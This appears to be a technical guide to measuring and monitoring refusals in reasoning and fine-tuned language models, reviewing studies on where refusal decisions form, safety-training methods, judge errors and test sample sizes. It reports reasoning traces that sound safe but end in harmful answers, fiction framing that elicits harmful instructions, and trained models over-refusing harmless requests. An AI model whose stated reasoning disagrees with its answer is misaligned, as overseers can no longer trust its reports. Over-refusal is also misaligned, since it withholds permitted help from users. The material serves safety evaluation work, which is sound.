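In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 2,446 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Three had learned to reason by imitating larger models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning, which included practice in reasoning about safety policies.

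For each request, a model wrote five reasoning traces and then five answers from each trace. A judge that saw only the request and the answer scored refusals 0 and other answers up to 1, depending on how specific and convincing they were. If the model decided whether to refuse before it started reasoning, answers to the same request should vary about as much within one trace as across all five.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across all traces | Standard deviation within one trace |
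|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

In all four models, answers varied less within a trace than across traces. Part of the difference comes from sample size, because five scores tend to show less spread than 25. If a model fully complied with a request 4% of the time whatever its trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.15 over 25 answers and 0.08 over five. Sample size could explain some of the drop in the other three models, but not the fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

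Single requests show the effect of the trace more clearly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces for a request about identity theft, and the researchers sampled ten answers from each. All ten answers scored 0 for three of the traces and 1 for the other two.

### One sentence or many

To find where the decision formed, the researchers kept the first sentence of a trace and had the model write the rest ten times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The decision has formed by the point where all ten continuations reach the same outcome.

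In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared early in the trace, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole trace. These results cover 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace, so they may not be typical. The two models differ in size and training, and the experiment can't show which caused the contrast.

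Small differences in the first sentence of the trace could reverse the outcome. When the DeepSeek model's trace began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", its answers averaged 0.98 over 15 runs. When it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", they all scored 0. In other examples too, the model tended to refuse after describing the request as someone else's and to comply after treating it as its own task. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen version, which had learned from the same larger model.

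Because both openings start with "Okay, so", the loss on the trace's first token wouldn't show whether the model will refuse. The openings first differ at "I'm" and "someone", neither of which would be on a list of typical refusal words.

### The arithmetic for a 2,000-token response

If the chance of refusing falls from 98% to 2% at one decision token, as in the worked example, but the response is 2,000 tokens long, the mean loss rises by only

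$$\frac{\ln(0.98/0.02)}{2000} \approx 0.002 \text{ nats}$$

This rise is a twentieth of the rise for a 100-token refusal. An improvement of 0.002 nats on each of the other tokens would cancel it.

The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B suggests that a single token does not always decide whether the model refuses. If a trace had 50 points where it could turn irreversibly towards compliance, and the model had the same probability of staying on course at each, that probability would have to be 0.9996 for the model to refuse 98% of the time and 0.925 for it to refuse 2% of the time.

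The chance of refusing is the product of the 50 probabilities, so the total loss rises by the same $\ln(0.98/0.02)$ as before, and the mean by the same 0.002 nats. But the loss at each point rises by only 0.08 nats, so no token stands out. The model would refuse only 2% of the time under sampling, but it would still refuse every time under greedy decoding, because continuing toward a refusal is still the more probable choice at every point.

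### Reasoning towards refusal, then complying

A trace that heads towards refusal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often the trace and the answer differed in safety. They counted a trace as safe if a classifier rated it safe overall, or if at least one sentence identified the harm and gave it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. On 313 harmful requests, the mismatch rate ranged from 0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

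These rates combine safe traces that led to unsafe answers with unsafe traces that led to safe answers. Zhou and colleagues describe the second kind as more common, but their totals imply the opposite for the 14-billion-parameter model. At least 65.8% of its traces were safe, compared with 61.0% of its answers, so safe traces with unsafe answers must outnumber the reverse by at least 4.8 percentage points. The two kinds add up to 26.2%, so the model reasoned safely and then answered unsafely on at least 15% of the requests. Some of these traces may have turned towards compliance before they ended, because a trace needed only one cautious sentence to count as safe.

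In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a possible sign of this failure inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. In safer models, it dropped little or not at all. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models with weak safety training answer immediately, the score dropped less and the models refused more often.

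The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than a coming refusal. If it does track refusal, the drop wouldn't show up in the loss on the tokens where it happens. Those last few tokens are a fixed marker that ends the trace, and a model can predict them almost perfectly whether or not it is about to refuse. The change would first affect the loss at the start of the answer.

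A trace can also look harmless without heading towards refusal. In one case from *Chain of Risk* (2026), the request was framed as content for a fictional game. The trace seemed fairly innocuous, but the answer contained usable harmful instructions.

Other evidence suggests that traces and answers usually agree. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested four models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most traces stayed safe, and when a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

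### Loss on the final answer alone

Computing the loss only on the refusal, and not on the trace before it, would score fewer tokens and make a change in the refusal's opening words easier to see. But teacher forcing still supplies the demonstration's trace as context, and that trace usually already contains the reasons for refusing.

What the model does depends on the traces it writes itself. For a request $x$ and possible traces $r$,

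$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose half of a model's own reasoning traces lead to refusal 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, so it refuses in 50% of runs. After the demonstration's trace, it gives the refusal's first token a probability of 0.99, so the loss on that token is 0.01 nats. If further training makes all the model's own traces the second kind, it will refuse in only 1% of runs. The loss on that token can stay at 0.01 nats, because the demonstration's trace hasn't changed.

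This is most plausible for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers hardly varied once the trace was fixed. The loss on the final answer would be more useful for detecting the failure Yin and colleagues describe, because a model that tends to comply even after a safe trace should also assign a low probability to refusing after the demonstration's trace.

The first token of the answer can still be informative if the model wrote the trace itself, but one trace is not enough. In the invented example, the refusal probability at that token would be either 99% or 1% for any single trace, so measuring the 50% refusal rate would require averaging over many traces.

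### SAVeR²: safety training throughout the response

Two designs from late 2026 change where the decision happens. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek models to identify a request's harmful intent in the reasoning trace and give an answer consistent with that trace. After a warm-up on 100 written examples, they used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o grading whether the trace assessed the request's safety, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agreed, and whether the answer was useful.

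The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The middle column is for a standard method that rewarded each response with a single safety score.

| Test | Before training | Single safety score | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 52.1% | 92.0% | 99.0% |
| Safe answers, WildJailbreak | 53.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Safe answers, Beyond Safe Answers | 71.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
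| Safe reasoning, Beyond Safe Answers | 24.6% | 27.3% | 77.9% |

The single score made almost all the answers safe but barely improved the reasoning. The reward for agreement seems to matter for the reasoning. When Sun and colleagues removed it, a combined score for reasoning and answers fell from 78.0 to 47.9, while safety on StrongREJECT fell only from 99.6% to 92.8%.

They also measured the KL divergence from the original model at each token position. On safety data it stayed high throughout the response, instead of fading after the first few tokens as it had in Llama 2 Chat. It stayed low on general data. This shows that training changed predictions throughout the safety responses. It doesn't show that the model was still deciding whether to refuse, because a new style of reasoning would have the same effect. If later training reversed all these changes, the loss on the model's safe responses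 would probably rise at many positions, and that would be easier to see in the mean loss than a change at one token.

The main drawback was that the trained model refused 47.7% of harmless requests, up from 4.7% for the original model. Adding harmless requests to the training data brought this down to 22.3%, while average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Average performance on maths, coding and knowledge tests hardly changed, though the score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

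### ShallowDefend: an explicit decision

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the decision at a fixed point before each reply. The model first writes a line assessing what the user wants, then a line with a label, such as COMPLY or REFUSE. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several conversation turns. One version of the training rewards the model when its final label is correct and it writes a reply. In the other, a judge scores the reply and the model can use a third label, SAFE-REDIRECT.

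| Model | Training | Safe replies, five test sets | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Harmless requests refused | Conversation quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 6.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | label reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 5.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 5.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | none | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 6.08 |
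| Qwen3 8B | label reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 7.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 6.96 |

After training with the label reward, both models refused more than half of a second set of harmless requests, up from 30.0% for Llama and 15.6% for Qwen.

The label had a large effect on the reply. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test set, and Llama did worse against human-written attacks than it had with no defence. Forcing the label to REFUSE made even untrained models reply safely every time. Forcing it to COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the choice of label.

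The KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained one given the same instructions was spread over the positions where the assessment would normally appear, peaking near the decision and then fading. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured it by teacher forcing on the original model's replies, which contained neither an assessment nor a label.

An explicit label gives developers a known position where they can measure the refusal margin, provided the model has written its own assessment first. The loss on a single label could still be misleading. In the three-label versions of Qwen3, 20% to 30% of sampled labels differed from the label chosen by greedy decoding, but every change was between REFUSE and SAFE-REDIRECT, and none of the replies was harmful.

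## Measuring refusal at checkpoints during fine-tuning

A developer can check directly whether fine-tuning is weakening a model's refusals by saving checkpoints and testing each one on harmful requests. These tests can reveal changes that don't show in the loss curve, but the results vary with the random seed, the test requests and the judge. Generating and judging responses also takes too long to repeat after every update. Between tests, a developer can track the refusal margin, which needs only one pass through the model per request.

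### Testing once per epoch

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 examples in each. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, with a checkpoint saved after each epoch, and was repeated with five random seeds. Each checkpoint then responded to the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model decided whether it had fulfilled each one.

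Both models became substantially more harmful on both datasets, but the size of the increase varied partly by chance. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama checkpoints trained identically except for the random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. That was the widest gap, and random sampling of the responses probably explains part of it. Scores also varied across five tests of the same checkpoint, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One checkpoint produced a reprimand when asked for abuse of Asian students, then wrote the abuse when given the same request again.

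Saving checkpoints once per epoch may also be too infrequent. With 64 examples per update, the first checkpoint came after about 229 updates, whereas six updates on harmful data were enough to undo most of Llama 2 Chat's refusals. On this schedule, a developer would have missed how refusals declined during such a collapse and seen only the result.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* measured accuracy on the new task as well as safety. The researchers trained four models on five datasets, with four settings each, and tested all 400 checkpoints on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. Accuracy was usually highest after the fifth and last epoch, so a developer would probably keep that checkpoint. Harmful responses generally increased in the first two epochs and then declined, ending close to their original level in both 8-billion-parameter models.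 Testing after one epoch would therefore have overstated the final model's danger.

The choice of test requests could reverse the conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful responses than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of requests from BeaverTails.

### Comparing training objectives

Comparing losses can't show which training objective is safest, because each objective defines its own loss. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead compared six objectives by the model's behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four subjects, stopped training at several fixed token counts, and tested the model on harmful requests combined with five kinds of jailbreak. The table gives harmful-response rates averaged over training lengths, with 95% confidence intervals.

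| Objective | What it does | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | imitates a response | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | 12.4 ± 1.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | explicitly requests bad behaviour in some training prompts | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 12.4 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% |
| DPO | favours one response over another | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 10.9 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.6 ± 1.7% |
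| Conditional fine-tuning | adds a control token, such as a "safe" label | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 10.8 ± 1.7% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | 11.8 ± 1.8% |
| ORPO | combines imitation with a preference between responses | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.5 ± 1.7% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | 11.5 ± 1.7% |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | penalises distance from the original model | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 11.0 ± 1.7% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | 11.7 ± 1.7% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the objectives gave similar results after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but diverged between 200,000 and 400,000. The rate of harmful responses rose fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and ended lowest with ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the ORPO model gave harmful responses to 8.7% of requests and solved 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%.

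The averages don't support the paper's description of supervised fine-tuning and DPO as consistently more vulnerable across subjects. Supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate in maths, and in the other three subjects all six intervals overlap. The evidence is better for a difference late in training than for a general ranking. ORPO and DPO also used unsafe responses as examples of what to avoid, which gave them safety information that ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacked.

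### Refusing and being harmless

A response can be harmless without being a refusal, or sound like a refusal and still contain harmful content. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often refusal and safety labels disagree. They fine-tuned six chat models on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three seeds for each amount, and compared these separate runs instead of following one run over time. A program searched the first 400 characters of each response for refusal phrases such as "I can't" and "I apologize", and Llama Guard 3 labelled the response safe or unsafe.

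Of 91,090 responses to harmful requests, 9,653 (10.6%) received conflicting labels. In 8,917 of these, the program found no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the response safe. Some responses were refusals in words the program didn't search for. Asked for lessons in cyberbullying, one model replied that it was best to be respectful and kind online. In one group of 535 such responses, 360 contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. A phrase search can also miss "can't" if it has a curly apostrophe, so the researchers standardised the apostrophes for some comparisons.

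In the other 736 responses, the program found a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated the response unsafe. A model can apologise and then comply, but Llama Guard may also have misjudged some of these responses. Counting every safe response as a refusal would have raised the overall refusal rate by 9 percentage points. The responses came from many altered models, so the program and Llama Guard may disagree less often on an ordinary chat model.

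Incoherent text also causes errors in counting refusals. Lee and colleagues counted a refusal only if its perplexity under the original model was below 50, which excludes most garbled text. But output that keeps repeating "I cannot" would pass, because repetition is easy to predict. Under a stricter check, 1,273 of 28,417 apparently coherent refusals were degenerate, mostly in one control condition.

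Judge models make mistakes in both directions. In *Vaccine*, the classifier counted the one-word reply "counterfeit" as harmless. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Llama Guard labelled many single-letter replies unsafe when they came from models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions. The Qwen3 4B checkpoint that was most accurate on those questions had a harmful-response rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning, but part of the increase was probably spurious. The researchers recommend reporting the perplexity of the responses alongside any safety score.

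Judges can also disagree about coherent answers. As Llama 3.2 1B trained on Alpaca, its harmful-response rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while its compliance rate rose. This can happen when a model complies badly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, one Llama checkpoint produced a rambling sentence about the economy when asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law. The judge counted the request as fulfilled, but a separate tool gave the text a toxicity score of 0.04 out of 1.

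For reasoning models, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately, because a model can produce harmful reasoning and still refuse in its answer. It also recommends reporting how often the model gives an answer, so that a missing answer doesn't count as a refusal.

### When a good answer isn't a refusal

Some developers no longer want a refusal in every doubtful case. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely could. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to either comply or refuse. o3 gave full technical details when asked about an electrical system for igniting fireworks, but refused to give the same information when the request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

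The newer method judges the response instead of the request. It teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while safe general advice scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer earns nothing, because its safety score is 0.

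Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, the new method made responses to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same for openly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

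They also graded how harmful the unsafe responses were. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in more than their safety training.

A falling refusal rate may be an improvement for a model trained this way. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks opens with "Sorry", declines to give the details and then offers safety advice. A phrase search would count this reply as a refusal but miss one that gave the same advice without apologising. The developer therefore has to measure harmfulness and helpfulness directly, and measure refusal only on requests the model should decline outright.

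### Computing the refusal margin

The worked example mostly used a single refusing opener, but real models have several. To compute the margin, a developer lists the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", and adds up their probabilities at the first position of the response. If the total is $P_R$, the refusal margin is

$$m = \ln\frac{P_R}{1-P_R}$$

This version compares the refusing openers with every other token. Another version compares them only with a list of compliant openers, whose total probability is $P_C$:

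$$m' = \ln\frac{P_R}{P_C}$$

Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.40, "Sorry" 0.10, "Sure" 0.20 and "Here" 0.10, and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. Then $m$ is 0 and $m'$ is 0.51. $m'$ can be misleading if fine-tuning moves most of the probability to unlisted openers, so it helps to record $P_R + P_C$ as well.

As in the worked example, the later tokens of a refusal don't dilute the margin, and a shift from "I" to "Sorry" doesn't lower it. The margin's sign also distinguishes refusing from complying, which first-token entropy can't do.

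*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability of a refusal opening in five models from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The corresponding margins fell from between 0.1 and 2.4 to between −3.5 and −2.6. If the entire drop in probability had been on the first token of a 100-token demonstration, the mean loss would have risen by only 0.02 to 0.03 nats. A defence called SafeHold kept the probability between 0.34 and 0.77, which the paper describes as recovering 63% to 83% of the drop, though the margin is still negative at 0.34.

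In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) checked the second version of the margin against actual responses from models that take spoken requests and reply in text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin agreed with a judge's label on 81% of 180 responses, and on 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. They had generated 60 of the 180 responses after altering the model's internal representations. Most of these 60 had margins near zero, and the sign agreed with the label on only 70% of them, compared with about 86% of the rest. The margin may therefore be least reliable when a model's behaviour is changing.

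The researchers made similar alterations to other models. Each lowered the margin by a similar amount, but the effects on behaviour were very different.

| Model | Original margin | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The original margin plus the change is negative for Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, and clearly positive for Ultravox and DeSTA. These sums are rough because the figures come from separate runs, but they suggest that the final margin matters more than the size of the drop.

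The opener lists can fail too. All 300 of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals began with "I'm" and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I", but another model might begin a compliant answer with "I'd be happy to help", which would count towards refusal. A first-token margin is also of little use when refusal or compliance is determined later in the response, as it often is in reasoning models.

Averaging margins over requests can hide failures, just as averaging the first-token loss can, because larger margins on some requests can outweigh new negative margins on others. The number of negative margins and the number of margins just above zero are therefore each more informative than the mean.

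### How many requests to test

If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ independently chosen requests, the standard error of the measured refusal rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests, the standard error of the refusal rate is 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so the model could still be complying with one request in ten. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

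A checkpoint that refuses every test request can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ requests is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on $q$ of about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After 100 refusals in 100 requests, the bound is about 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. The bound covers only requests like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to a new kind of jailbreak.

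Using the same requests at every checkpoint makes comparisons more precise because differences in difficulty between requests cancel out. Suppose refusals fall from 95 to 90 out of 100, with six requests changing from refusal to compliance and one changing the other way. The standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 if each checkpoint had received different requests. Even so, if changes in either direction were equally likely, seven changes would split at least this unevenly one time in eight.

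Sampling several responses to each request can reveal failures that a single response would miss. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and judged whether each response was harmful by a majority vote of three judge models. The responses were never harmful for 2,607 prompts, always harmful for 5, and sometimes harmful for the other 2,388. For half of those 2,388 prompts, fewer than about one in ten responses were harmful. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 64 samples on average, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response is 1.6% with one sample and 7.6% with five.

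Adding new requests can improve an estimate of the refusal rate more than drawing extra samples from the same requests. Ten samples from each of 100 requests are as good as 1,000 requests if the model has the same 5% chance of failing to refuse each one. But if it always fails on five of the 100 requests and never on the others, the extra samples add nothing.

### A monitoring routine

A developer could combine these measurements as follows. The numbers are only a starting point, for a model that should refuse harmful requests outright.

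| Measurement | Test requests | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal margins | 300 harmful and 300 harmless | before training, after each of the first 20 updates, then every 50 updates |
| Responses, five per request | the same 600 | before training, after 10 updates, after each epoch, and whenever the margins shift |
| Separate labels for refusal and harmfulness | all sampled responses | whenever the developer samples responses |
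| Repeated training with three to five seeds | the same 600 | when comparing training methods |

The test requests should stay the same at every checkpoint and be kept out of the training data. With 300 harmful requests, a measured refusal rate of 95% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and a perfect score puts an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Temperature and other settings should match those users will get. If users can choose the temperature, the developer should test more than one.

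A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with no harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The average rate of unsafe responses on three broader test sets fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of safe requests in the XSTest set rose from 2% to 74%. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training on the prompts that most often produced harm cut harmful responses to new jailbreaks from 11.5% to 2.1%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts written in the same style from 22.4% to 83.8%.

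Pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject make a more demanding test. *Safety for Whom?* used 1,539 such pairs. Adding similar pairs to the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Testing a model on harmless requests is most useful when done at every checkpoint, not just the last. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured harmful responses to 320 requests after each of three training stages, but measured refusals of harmless requests only before the first stage and after the last. Its results therefore can't show which stage changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

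Labelling each response for both refusal and harmfulness distinguishes safe help from refusal, and a failed refusal from a harmful answer. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) combines a phrase search with a judge's harmfulness score from 1 to 5, and follows some training runs for 1,000 updates. The phrase search takes little compute, but a second judge model trained to recognise refusals would catch more refusals with unusual wording. A person should read the responses on which the labels conflict, along with a random sample of the others, since both judges can make the same mistake.

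Before relying on the margins, the developer should check that their signs match the labels on responses from the starting model. The developer should repeat this check at later checkpoints, because fine-tuning can introduce new openers. For a reasoning model, the margin should be measured at the start of the final answer, after the model's own reasoning.

With dozens of checkpoints, some apparent drops will occur by chance. If the margins drop, it is therefore worth sampling responses, and if the sampled refusal rate drops, it is worth sampling again, preferably with new requests. Repeated training runs matter more for comparing methods than for deciding whether one particular checkpoint is safe to release, because a lucky seed can make one method look better than another.

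### The cost, and the remaining uses of loss

Each full test in this routine generates 3,000 responses, or 600,000 tokens at 200 tokens per response, and two judge models then make 6,000 decisions. Ten tests would need 6 million tokens and 60,000 decisions. Computing the margins takes one pass over each of the 600 requests, with no generation or judging. Computing the loss on 300 safety demonstrations takes 300 passes over somewhat longer text, so margins and loss need broadly similar amounts of compute.

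Loss is still worth recording because it can reveal problems mostly unrelated to refusals. A sudden spike may mean that the learning rate is too high, and an unexpected starting value may mean that the chat format is wrong or that the loss covers the wrong tokens. Loss on held-out examples can also show whether the model is learning to predict new responses or only memorising the ones it has seen.

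Loss on safety demonstrations can also give a warning, as it did in *Vaccine* and *Lisa*. A sharp rise during a run is a good reason to do the behavioural tests early, but flat or falling loss doesn't justify skipping them.
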